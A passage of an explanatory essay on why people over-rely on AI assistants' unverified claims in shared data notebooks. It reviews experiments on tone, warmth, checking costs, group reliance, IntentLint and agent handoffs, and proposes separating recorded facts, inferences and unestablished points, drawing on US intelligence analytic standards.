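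Participants may instead have gone along with the AI by default, without concluding anything about what it knew, because they never saw the answers and a plain opening gave them no reason for doubt. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling participants that the assistant never hedges. If participants had been treating the plain wording as a claim to know, they should then rely on the assistant less.

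Polish may work in a similar way, if readers take ease of reading as a sign of truth, but there is little direct evidence for this. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) quotes the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave as saying that people give up their own reasoning most readily when output is "delivered fluently, confidently, or with minimal friction". But their experiments randomised whether the AI was right, not how fluently it wrote, so the role of fluent wording is their interpretation. A 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues found that people judged information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in it, when it came in a conversation rather than as static text, but a chat differs from an encyclopedia page in several ways besides polish. The finding that longer explanations raise belief without improving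 judgement is closer to what we would expect if polish mattered, though length is not the same as polish.

### A warm tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how people check its answers. In the study, 199 adults answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, in a random arrangement. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone had a web search button on the page and could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

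People still over-relied on the chatbot when they could check its answers. Their odds of answering correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Because the researchers randomised whether the chatbot was right, its errors must have caused much of that gap.

I'd treat a chatbot's warmth as a plausible minor cause of answers going unchecked. Yazan and colleagues report that warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with the chatbot, both when it was wrong (2.05 times, p = .030) and when it was right (1.93 times, p = .057). They find it especially worrying that only the effect for wrong answers was significant, but the two estimates are almost identical, and their p-values fall on either side of the conventional .05 cut-off. Warmth more likely increases agreement in general, if it has any effect. Across all the answers together, its effect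 on agreement was not significant (p = .077), and it did not significantly change how accurate participants were or whether they checked.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes effort now, and the benefit is uncertain. A reader who compared the two would check a statement when

q × d × L > C

where q is the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds and fixes the error, L is the loss if the error stays, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose that a false explanation would cost the colleague ten hours of wasted work, that a check takes 20 minutes, and that it would catch an error half the time. If she thinks the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves her 15 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 600) and isn't worth 20. If the true rate for causal claims is 20%, it saves an hour. Her break-even point is an error rate of about 7%.

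A confident tone does its harm through q, by making the error look less likely than it is. But d matters just as much. The shop's data table could not have exposed the error, so asking whoever sets the returns policy would have been a better check.

Experiments give this account some support. When Shaw and Nave added incentives to one of their experiments, participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Raising the stakes made people more careful, as the formula predicts, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

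People don't seem to decide afresh whether to check each answer, though. In the warmth study, 82 of the 199 participants visited an ordinary website on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether they looked. This looks like habit, but participants did go to the web more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, and 115 said they checked only under certain conditions. Habit can also be sensible, because deciding each time takes effort too.

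Checking did not reliably improve accuracy either. People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants had anchored on the chatbot's answer and accepted a single source that agreed with it. The researchers made this likely by using the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that seemed to confirm the error. People who tended to consult other AI tools did score higher, but the same person scored no higher on the questions where she consulted more of them. The result may therefore reflect differences between the people who use several tools and those who don't, more than any benefit from the tools.

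### Past accuracy and existing trust

A reader who has seen an assistant get many things right has good reason to lower her estimate of q. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, three groups of 25 people played 50 rounds of trivia about capital cities and learned after each round whether their decision had been right. One group had an AI whose wording always matched its accuracy. After about 20 rounds, these players relied on the AI 99% of the time when it used strong phrases and about 1% of the time when it hedged.

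For a second group, the AI worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and players accepted them 73% of the time. The AI's wording was reliable for the remaining 30 rounds, yet these players made the right decision in only 86% of them. A third group instead saw five correct answers with hedges in the early rounds, and made the right decision in 98% of the later ones. Confident wrong answers early on seem to do more lasting damage than hedged correct ones, although the groups were small and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

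These players improved because someone told them when they were wrong, but a person working in a notebook gets no such feedback. If nobody discovers that the supplier claim is false, the colleague will remember it as another time the assistant helped, and she will be a little less likely to check the next claim.

The warmth study tests this idea only weakly. Whether the chatbot's first answer was right did not predict later checking, but participants got no feedback in the survey on whether it was right. Existing trust in chatbots was a much stronger predictor. People with more trust checked outside sources less, agreed more with wrong answers, and did better when the chatbot was right. These are correlations, and the researchers measured trust after the task, so catching the chatbot in an error may have lowered the trust some participants reported.

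### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reasoning. The largest recent experiments relevant to it are in Shaw and Nave's 2026 preprint, *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that takes place in an AI, and use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting its output with minimal scrutiny.

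The study's 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer but can be solved with a little thought. They could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer correctly on some trials and incorrectly on others, at random. They did so on more than half of the trials. *From cognitive load to cognitive surrender* (maroffo, 2026) reports that, compared with working alone, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people were also more confident in the answers they had adopted.

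Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that wrong AI answers caused people to give wrong answers they would otherwise have avoided. It is less clear why people followed the AI. Automation bias implies that they deferred because the source was a machine, but showing that would require comparing the AI with an equally confident human adviser, whom people might have followed just as readily. Daily AI News' *Cognitive surrender leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* also reports that people who saw AI as authoritative were more easily misled, and that those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less easily misled, but these are only correlations.

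### Five patterns of behaviour

The experiments so far record people's final answers. To see what people do before they accept an error, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses of 77 people recruited at two universities. Participants worked on a split screen, with the task on one side and a GPT-4 chatbot and a search engine on the other. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include particular errors and to defend them if anyone objected.

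There were three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- **Quiz.** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking with plausible reasons. The measure of over-reliance was how much further a person's ranking strayed from the expert one with the chatbot's help than without it.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word science article. The chatbot's version contained 11 errors, such as the claim that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had particulates.
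- **Trip plan.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen, and the chatbot supplied 20 false details, including wrong admission prices. In this task and the summary, over-reliance was the share of planted errors that survived into the final text.

The researchers cut the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Of 154 groups, 54 passed reliability checks, and 18 of those showed clearly high or low over-reliance. The researchers described five patterns, based on the most typical sequences and on what participants wrote about their strategies.

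| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip plan | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip plan | Pattern absent | Scrolled slowly through the task before using the chatbot |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Looked back before each ranking choice | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items alone |
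| Moving around the text | Summary | Scrolled fast to an obvious spot and moved a long block of text | Placed the cursor precisely and made small changes |
| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | Paused, typed and deleted a follow-up question, then accepted the answer | Pattern absent |

The last pattern is the most interesting for explaining why errors go unchecked, because these people did have doubts. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me." The researchers describe this as noticing a possible problem without acting on it effectively. Asking the same chatbot again felt like a check, but it was unlikely to succeed because the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors. In the formula above, these participants incurred C for a d of almost zero. Only nine people showed this pattern, and a model without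 such instructions might have backed down.

The study is correlational, a limitation stated in the paper. Frequent pasting may cause over-reliance, or people who have already decided to accept the answer may paste more. A tight deadline, low motivation or unfamiliarity with the subject could also cause both the pasting and the over-reliance. The researchers also told participants to complete the tasks with the chatbot and warned that those who didn't take the experiment seriously might be paid less, which may have discouraged some from working alone. Each pattern comes from only one or two tasks, so it is unclear whether, for example, pausing before a prompt predicts over-reliance in trip planning.

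The researchers also did not count the correct statements that participants threw away in the summary and the trip plan, so the study does not measure under-reliance in those two tasks.

### When accepting without checking is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since people may do well to defer to a system that is statistically better than they are. If a right AI answer adds 25 points to accuracy and a wrong one removes 15, as in their figures, having the AI raises accuracy overall whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be 21 points, provided that people followed it to the same extent. Pires points out in *Surrendering to AI* that, under time pressure, participants without AI got 32.6% of the puzzles right, while those who used it and received accurate answers got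 71.3%. That comparison excludes participants who received wrong answers, so it shows the best case.

An experiment in which the AI is often wrong by design will make accepting its answers look more foolish than it would be with a good assistant. Although accepting everything is better than having no AI, it isn't necessarily the best policy, because a reader can also choose which statements to check.

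Suppose that the shop's assistant adds 100 statements to the notebook over a few months. Eighty are calculations, of which 99% are right, and 20 are causal claims, of which 60% are right. The assistant is right 91% of the time overall, and a busy analyst could easily decide to trust it. Using the earlier figures for the cost of a check and of an error:

| Policy | Time spent checking | Expected time saved | Net gain |
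|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours |
| Check everything | 33 hours | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| Check only the causal claims | 7 hours | 40 hours | 33 hours |

Accepting the calculations without checking them is the right decision here, but accepting the causal claims unchecked is harmful. To follow the third policy, the colleague has to recognise the 20 causal claims as she reads, and the assistant wrote them in the same plain style as the calculations.

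## What changes when several people share the workspace?

In a shared workspace, the person who relies on an AI's answer is often not the person who asked for it. The colleague on the shop's team found two sentences in a notebook but never saw the prompt or the assistant's reply. She could not tell whether a teammate had written the sentences, checked them or only pasted them in.

A team isn't necessarily more critical than one person, even though it has more people who might catch the error. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that groups accepted more of an AI's recommendations than individuals did, both right and wrong. There is less evidence about teams of data analysts, and the request to see facts first comes from one participant in a study of five.

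### Where the request for facts first comes from

*IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026), a paper for the November 2026 UIST conference on user interfaces, reports the request. The researchers first collected 15 common problems in collaborative data analysis from 25 earlier papers, such as a colleague's code overwriting a variable that others depend on, or a team keeping no record of why it cleaned the data as it did. They then built all 15 into a Jupyter notebook about house prices, as if two users had worked on it.

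Five analysts aged 23 to 26, each with more than three years' experience, went through the 15 scenarios in sessions of 60 to 80 minutes. They described aloud what they understood of each user's actions and how an AI assistant might help.

The analysts found an AI's changes more disruptive than other people's, partly because they could rarely ask an agent what a change was meant to do. One analyst, P1, wanted the AI's uncertainty to be visible, and remarked that a human collaborator can usually guess that something is a mistake, while an AI may treat every human decision as correct. Another, P2, preferred an AI that asks a clarifying question to one that fills the gap with an inference.

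In their only sentence on the facts-first request, Feng and colleagues write that participants wanted facts to come before inferred content, with a clear distinction between the two, but they cite only P2. The paper therefore supports attributing this preference to one analyst and doesn't show that the other four shared it.

P2 may also have meant a different kind of inference. Just before the request, the paper lists the context participants wanted to see: factual details of the notebook, the stated and inferred intentions of colleagues and AI assistants, and suggested next steps. "Inferred content" in that passage seems to mean mainly guesses about what somebody was trying to do. Applying the request to causal claims, such as the one about the supplier, is reasonable but goes beyond what P2 may have meant.

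The five disagreed about how much context they wanted. Some preferred a detailed view and others a lighter one with the facts and relevant background. They also cared about timing. P3 wanted non-urgent suggestions to wait for a natural pause, such as when an analyst commits changes to the team's shared version.

An earlier study gives some support to the point about timing. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance?*, Gu, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) gave 13 analysts a notebook assistant that a hidden researcher operated with help from ChatGPT. Nine analysts felt that suggestions they had found unhelpful would have been useful at another moment. Like P3's remark, this is a preference, and neither study measured whether better timing leads people to accept fewer errors.

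### How IntentLint works

Feng and colleagues derived three design guidelines from the interviews. A tool should record people's intentions in a form that both colleagues and AI systems can use, bring up relevant context when someone acts, and let the team revise its conventions. None of the guidelines concerns the order of facts and inferences, and the researchers' own tool doesn't put facts first.

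Programmers use linters to flag suspicious code before it runs. IntentLint, an extension for the code editor VS Code, does something similar for the prompts that analysts send to assistants such as GitHub Copilot. It relies on a list of rules that the team shares. Each rule has these parts:

- a name and an author, who may be a person or the system
- a severity level (information, warning or error)
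- a description and a trigger condition in ordinary language
- the context, meaning whatever in the notebook gave rise to the rule

The list starts with ten default rules, one of which requires prompts to say explicitly which data they refer to. Suppose an analyst types "add correlation analysis of all the variables":

1. One AI agent compares the prompt with the rules and a summary of the notebook, and flags "all the variables" as too vague.
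2. A second agent suggests a rewording that names particular variables from the notebook.
3. A third agent proposes a new, more specific rule about correlation analyses.
4. The analyst can revise the prompt or go ahead anyway, and can accept, edit or reject the proposed rule.

An accepted rule goes to the whole team, and IntentLint checks everyone's later prompts against it. Individuals can switch a rule off in their own workspace.

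The author and context fields meet part of P2's request, because a reader can see whether a person or the system wrote a rule and what it is based on. But a proposed rule is itself an inference about what someone intended, and only one analyst has to approve it before it applies to all her colleagues. The system records who wrote code less precisely. The notebook summary that its agents read lists a cell's author as the user who wrote or last edited it, and the published format has no separate field for AI-generated code. An analyst who pastes in an assistant's code would presumably be listed as its author.

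IntentLint would probably not have stopped the shop's mistake, because none of its default rules covers unsupported claims about causes. A teammate who anticipated the problem could have written a rule that warns against building on an unconfirmed cause, and the system might then have flagged the colleague's prompt for a forecast.

### What the test with 16 analysts measured

Feng and colleagues recruited 16 people with experience of collaborative data analysis at a local university. Each spent 20 minutes with IntentLint and 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot as a baseline, in varying order. One task was about house sales, and the other was about salaries and staff turnover. Participants worked alone, on notebooks that the researchers had pre-filled to simulate colleagues' work.

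| | IntentLint | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edits, all participants | 75 | 40 |
| Direct code edits, all participants | 18 | 33 |
| "The system accurately identified potential problems" (median, out of 7) | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Understood the collaborator's intent well enough to build on the work (median, out of 7) | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Workload (median; no reliable difference) | 2.67 | 2.92 |

These results describe how people worked and how they felt about it. Feng and colleagues say they set out to test the experience of collaborating, not whether the analyses improved. More prompt edits may mean better prompts, or only that the tool kept flagging them. The large gap on identifying problems is unsurprising, since IntentLint differs from the baseline by warning users about conflicts with colleagues' work.

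Participants accepted 86 of the 157 rules the system proposed. The researchers take this as a sign that the proposals suited the participants' concerns. However, some participants accepted nearly every rule as a safety net, so the acceptance rate doesn't show whether the proposals were good or the reviewers were lenient. For a closer measure of correctness, two people judged 860 pairs of prompts and rules. The system's decisions about whether a rule applied agreed with theirs at 0.86 on average, but only at 0.64 for the worst rule. It raised some false alarms, for instance when two unrelated cells used the same variable name.

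One participant's remark suggests that people can also over-rely on a checking tool. After resolving a conflict that IntentLint had flagged, P15 felt able to say that the generated code looked good "by just looking at these panels and warnings". But the tool checks the prompt before the assistant writes any code. An empty panel means that the prompt broke none of the team's rules, and the code can still be wrong. The paper doesn't report whether the code P15 accepted was correct.

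The test also never compared a version that showed facts first with one that didn't, so it provides no evidence for or against P2's request.

### How one inference spreads through a team

An unsupported claim can gain credibility as it passes from person to person, even if nobody adds evidence. Suppose the shop's assistant had been more careful and had told the analyst, in a chat window, that the new supplier "may have" caused the rise and that it had no information about changes in policy. She pastes the conclusion into the notebook without the caveat about policy, shortens "may have caused" to "caused", and closes the chat. According to earlier research that Feng and colleagues cite, teams often don't keep their prompts, so her colleague probably can't recover the doubts she left out.

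In a shared workspace, a colleague can mistake an AI's guess for a teammate's finding. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews in which some data scientists trusted a colleague's analyses and might not audit the code. They would trust an AI's guess in the same way if it looked like a colleague's work.

Uncertainty about authorship can also make readers trust comments too little. In the IntentLint test, one participant was sceptical of notebook comments because "most comments are AI-generated anyway". If readers can't tell who wrote what, they may ignore even a warning that a teammate has checked.

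Finally, later prompts build on the claim. An assistant that uses the notebook as context has no more reason to doubt the claim than the colleague has. In the interviews by Feng and colleagues, undocumented assumptions passed unnoticed into the code that AI assistants generated. When the colleague asks for a forecast, the assistant can take it as given that the supplier is at fault and correctly calculate the saving from that assumption. A manager who sees only the forecast would have to trace it back through two documents and a deleted chat to find the guess.

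The evidence for this sequence is fragmentary, and some of it comes from interview remarks or second-hand reports. It shows that each step is plausible, but not how often a whole team goes through all of them.

### How analysts check an AI's analysis

The claim would stop spreading if somebody along the way checked it properly. To see how professionals check such claims, Gu and colleagues gave 22 analysts finished AI analyses. In the study's scenario, an intern had produced each one with an AI assistant and wasn't sure it was right. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and could search and sort the data at every stage.

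In 41 of the 52 checks, the analysts began with the AI's own account of what it had done. They tended to turn to the data once something looked wrong. Thirty-nine of the 52 analyses contained an error, but the analysts noticed a possible problem in only 34 checks, so they suspected nothing in at least five faulty analyses. They were looking for mistakes and had just practised on an example that contained one. A colleague who reads a notebook for another purpose will probably notice less.

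Starting from the AI's account also misled two of the analysts. One used the explanation and code to work out what the final table should look like, then accepted the table because it matched. This analyst was checking the AI's work against the AI's own reasoning. Someone who checked the supplier story the same way would ask whether new packaging could lead to damage and whether damage could lead to returns, and would find each step believable.

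Some analysts found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI wrote that it was unclear which year a column of past ranks referred to. The researchers didn't control which tasks came with stated assumptions, so those errors may have been easier to find anyway. Still, a stated assumption gives the reader something specific to look up. With the note "Assuming no change in the returns policy", the shop's colleague would have known what to ask.

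The assistants in this study made plain mistakes, such as using the wrong column. Current assistants probably make fewer of these, which would give readers less practice at catching them. The analysts' habit of starting with the AI's explanation is less likely to have changed.

### Handoffs between AI agents

The next reader of a notebook may be another AI agent. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) tested how far one agent's judgement influences the agents that receive it. The researchers built chains of three language models, drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent judged whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in the 2025 recall votes, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for).

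All three agents had the same official evidence. In the main condition, only the first agent also saw ten social-media comments, most of which favoured recall. The comments moved its position by 0.171 towards recall. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, so a little less than half of it remained after two handoffs.

The researchers then varied what each agent passed on. They measured how far the later agents drifted from the position that the same model took on the official evidence alone:

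| What the agents passed on | Average drift in later agents |
|---|---|
| Numbers (position and confidence) and the written reason | +0.097 |
| Written reason only | +0.067 |
| Numbers only | +0.021 |

The written reasons had more influence than the numbers. A reason could still say which side it favoured, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the wording. It also doesn't show whether a low confidence figure would weaken a persuasive reason, because the researchers didn't vary the confidence on its own. For the shop, the result suggests that a fluent paragraph about flimsy packaging would sway the next agent more than a label saying "cause: supplier, 80%".

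A reviewer who searched the transcripts for borrowed claims would have missed nearly all of this influence. Only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons repeated a claim from the comments, and its position still moved by 0.147 when its reasons repeated none.

It is encouraging that the shift faded, but that depended on the later agents having good evidence of their own, because they moved back towards what it implied. In the shop, the next agent would have the same data table, with no column for the return period, and might make the same guess about the supplier on its own.

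Agents also repeated the position they received in 76% of handoffs from the same model, compared with 53% of handoffs from a different one. Two copies of a model may simply interpret the evidence similarly. Whatever the reason, a team whose members all use the same assistant gets fewer independent opinions than it has agents.

No people took part in this experiment, and the recall questions had no agreed right answer, so it measured influence rather than over-reliance. It did not test whether human readers also discount a colleague's numbers and absorb the reasons.

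### Do more readers catch more errors?

If each reader has a 30% chance of catching an error, and the readers' chances are independent, at least one of three readers will catch it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). This is the argument for putting an analysis where the whole team can see it.

Colleagues' checks are not independent when they all lack the same information. Ten colleagues who compare the supplier claim with the same data table will all miss the longer return period, while one colleague from customer service might already know about it. Catching this kind of error depends more on who reads the sentence than on how many people read it.

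Each reader's 30% chance of catching an error may also fall as the team grows, because each can assume that another has checked. If it falls below about 11%, three readers together are less likely to catch the error than one careful reader with a 30% chance.

It may seem reasonable to each person to leave checking to others. In the earlier example, a check caught an error half the time and was worthwhile if the claim had more than about a 7% chance of being wrong. Suppose 20% of the assistant's causal claims are wrong and any earlier checks were independent.

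| What the colleague believes | Chance that the claim is wrong | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked it | 20% | Yes |
| One teammate checked it and left it in | 11% | Yes |
| Two teammates checked it and left it in | 6% | No |

If those two teammates skipped the check for the same reason, the real chance is still 20%.

Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 93 people working alone and 92 groups of two or three judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person or group decided six cases and saw a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that several US states have used. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer.

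| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance rate | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy between individuals and groups could easily be chance. Individuals accepted the AI's correct predictions 10 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, and groups did so 8 points more often. Discussion made people agree with the AI more often, but there was no sign that it helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

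Whether this makes groups better or worse depends on how accurate the AI is. COMPAS was right on about 57% of the cases. Each question had only two answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction gave the right one. If the two error rates stayed the same, groups would outscore individuals whenever the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, groups would score about 67% and individuals about 60%. But a team that wants extra readers to catch the AI's mistakes should worry about the 68%.

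The chat logs suggest several reasons for the groups' higher agreement. Some groups opened their discussion with the AI's prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. It also served as a tiebreaker, as when one participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

Other groups overruled the AI. In one, a member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and persuaded the other two. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups reject a prediction when somebody disagrees strongly, and follow it when everybody is unsure. Most of the shop's team would be unsure what caused the returns, so they might follow the AI's explanation.

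The experiment provides little evidence about whether group members left the checking to each other. Afterwards, participants divided the credit or blame for each answer. Group members gave the AI more credit for right answers than individuals did, but group members and individuals didn't differ reliably in how they assigned blame for wrong ones. Shares of blame don't measure how carefully each person read the case, though.

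Groups don't always rely more on AI when a task gets harder. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, had 256 people plan trips in pairs with advice from an imperfect AI. Pairs were less accurate when they had more constraints or less certain information, but they also disagreed with the AI more. The advice still helped them improve their first answers, especially in the complex tasks. Everyone worked in pairs, so the study can't show whether having a partner helped.

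Another way to get more opinions is to add AI advisers, but the gains seem limited. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one at predicting incomes (about 74% against 71%) and dating outcomes (68% against 64%). Five advisers brought no further benefit, and the number of advisers didn't consistently change how much people relied on them.

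These participants all had to give an answer about the case in front of them. Colleagues who share a notebook usually read it at different times and for different purposes, so they have less need for the AI as a tiebreaker. But they also don't have a conversation in which one doubter can persuade the rest.

### Proposals for shared workspaces

Several of these papers recommend changes to shared workspaces that they didn't test. Hsu and colleagues propose that each handoff should preserve the origin of its content and mark which parts are backed by a source. This is close to the second half of P2's request, a clear distinction between facts and inferences, but it doesn't specify which should come first.

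Gu and colleagues studied how analysts verify AI analyses and recommend that assistants state their assumptions about the data every time. Some participants distrusted tables and charts because they couldn't tell how the system had produced them. The researchers therefore also want analysts to separate what an AI generated from what ordinary software calculated, since software gives the same result each time it runs on the same data and an AI may not.

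Feng and colleagues suggest linking rules to comments, extending the checks to team chat and adding brief review checkpoints. They also call for a long-term trial, because a 20-minute session with one person can't show whether a team's rules become outdated or start to contradict each other.

A review checkpoint could reduce the risk that everyone leaves the checking to someone else, if it records what the reviewer checked. If a teammate recalculated the 6.3% return rate and marked the whole cell as reviewed, the sentence about the supplier would look reviewed too.

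## How can a fact be told from an inference in an analysis?

To tell a fact from an inference, an analyst can ask how the statement could be verified. If opening the data, rerunning the code or reading a named source would settle it, the statement is factual. If it could still be false even when the data, code and sources are all correct, it is an inference. This test sorts most sentences in an ordinary analysis, but it doesn't show which ones are safe to rely on. Language models often treat an inference as if the data had confirmed it.

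### A note on twelve house sales

Suppose a team keeps a shared notebook on twelve house sales in one village, and an AI assistant adds this note: "The raw file contains two autumn sales above £700,000. Maya dropped these rows as outliers. The median price was £320,000 in spring and £290,000 in autumn. Timing drives price. Sellers should wait for spring."

| Sentence | Kind of statement | What would verify it |
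|---|---|---|
| The raw file contains two autumn sales above £700,000. | Recorded data | Opening the raw file |
| The median price was £320,000 in spring and £290,000 in autumn. | Computed result | Rerunning the calculation on the same rows |
| Timing drives price. | Interpretation | Comparing similar houses that sold at different times of year |
| Maya dropped these rows as outliers. | Guess about a colleague's intention | Asking Maya, or finding a comment she wrote at the time |
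| Sellers should wait for spring. | Recommendation | Checking the claims behind it and what the seller wants |

The first two rows of the table are factual and the other three are inferred. But opening the file confirms only what somebody typed into it. To find out whether a house really sold for £750,000, the team would need the deed.

The sentence about Maya combines two claims. The notebook's edit history can show that somebody using her account removed the rows, but "as outliers" is a guess about why. Suppose each of the two entries was a pair of houses sold together at a single price, and Maya removed them because the analysis was about single houses. The guess would still look plausible, since both prices are at least double any of the others. A colleague who believed it might wrongly put the rows back, on the grounds that expensive houses are real sales too.

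"Timing drives price" could be false even if both medians are right, because the spring houses may have been larger or in better condition. The recommendation also depends on the seller's circumstances, so sales data alone can't settle it. A seller who would have to pay another six months of mortgage to wait for spring might do better selling in autumn, even if spring prices are higher.

### Four hard cases

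In this example, the median depends on the dropped rows. In thousands of pounds, the spring prices were 280, 300, 320, 340 and 360. The autumn prices were 240, 270, 290, 325, 335, 720 and 750.

| Rows in the calculation | Spring median | Autumn median | Higher season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two sales above £700,000 | £320,000 | £290,000 | Spring, by £30,000 |
| All twelve sales | £320,000 | £325,000 | Autumn, by £5,000 |

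All these medians are calculated correctly, but which season looks more expensive depends on which rows are included, and choosing the rows is a judgement. The assistant could fix its sentence by starting it with "Without the two sales above £700,000". A reader could then check the whole sentence and see which decision to ask about.

A quotation can pass the test even if its source is unreliable. Suppose the note also quotes an estate agent's leaflet: "Spring buyers pay 10% more." The leaflet does contain those words, but the agent may have made up the figure. A hurried reader will take it as a fact that spring buyers pay more, when the quotation only shows what the leaflet says.

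A report can mislead its readers even when it quotes a source accurately, and the consequences can be serious. Before the 2003 Iraq war, an informant codenamed Curveball was arguably the most important source for the claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts that the only American intelligence official to have met him warned the CIA about his credibility.

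**A summary can be accurate but selective.** "In the cleaned table, the two most expensive houses sold in spring and the two cheapest in autumn" is true, but it leaves out that two of the five remaining autumn houses sold for more than the spring median. A reviewer who checked only the rows it mentions would find nothing wrong, so somebody has to compare it with the whole table and ask what a reader will conclude from it.

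An inference can be safer to rely on than a recorded fact. If the table gives the floor area of a four-bedroom house as 12 square metres, an analyst who infers that somebody left off a zero is more likely to be right than one who uses the recorded figure.

### Two classes, a scale or a third class

In all the hard cases, "fact" and "inference" describe where a statement comes from, but a reader also wants to know how likely it is to be true. For example, the missing zero is a nearly certain inference, while "Timing drives price" is a weak one.

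A scale of likelihood would separate those two. But if it replaced the classes, readers couldn't tell from "80% likely" whether to open the file or ask Maya. A scale also needs someone who can estimate the figure. Language models often express high confidence whether or not they are right, so if the assistant filled in the scale by itself, a weak claim could look as if it had been measured.

A third class, for what the material does not establish, is more useful for a shared notebook. With it, the assistant could have written:

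| Class | Content of the note |
|---|---|
| Recorded or computed | Somebody using Maya's account removed two autumn sales, at £720,000 and £750,000. Without them, the median price is £320,000 in spring and £290,000 in autumn. With them, the autumn median is £325,000. |
| Inferred | Houses may sell for more in spring. Maya may have seen the two sales as outliers. |
| Not established | The notebook contains no reason for the removal. The table has no column for size or condition, so it cannot separate the effect of the season from differences between the houses. |

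The last row lists open questions, whereas the other two rank claims. The online shop's colleague lacked such a list. If the returns policy had appeared under "not established", she would have had a question to ask. The label "inferred" on the supplier claim would only have given her a reason to be careful.

Two classes, facts and inferences, are enough to direct a check, but not to show what is missing. Adding a third class for what the analysis does not establish does both, and the team can add likelihoods to the inferences where somebody has grounds for them. The third class has no natural limit, so it could include gaps that no reader cares about, such as what the weather was like on each viewing day.

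### The rule for US intelligence analysts

American intelligence agencies have had a written rule about this for almost twenty years, and it offers one way to keep the third class short. The rule came after the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons. RAND, a research organisation, quotes the official commission on that failure as finding that analysts "were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". Those assumptions, like the assistant's remark about Maya, were guesses about what somebody had in mind.

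In 2004 Congress passed a law under which reviewers must examine whether intelligence reports properly distinguish the underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions and judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned this into Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine standards of "analytic tradecraft", and the third of them covers the separation. It has three categories:

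- underlying information, which analysts use as evidence
- assumptions, defined as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument"
- judgements, defined as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions"

In the house-sales note, the prices are information and "Timing drives price" is a judgement. The note leaves out the assumption that connects them, which is that the spring and autumn houses were otherwise alike. ODNI tells analysts to state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills a key gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. By this rule, the note should mention that the column for house size is missing, but not the weather on viewing days.

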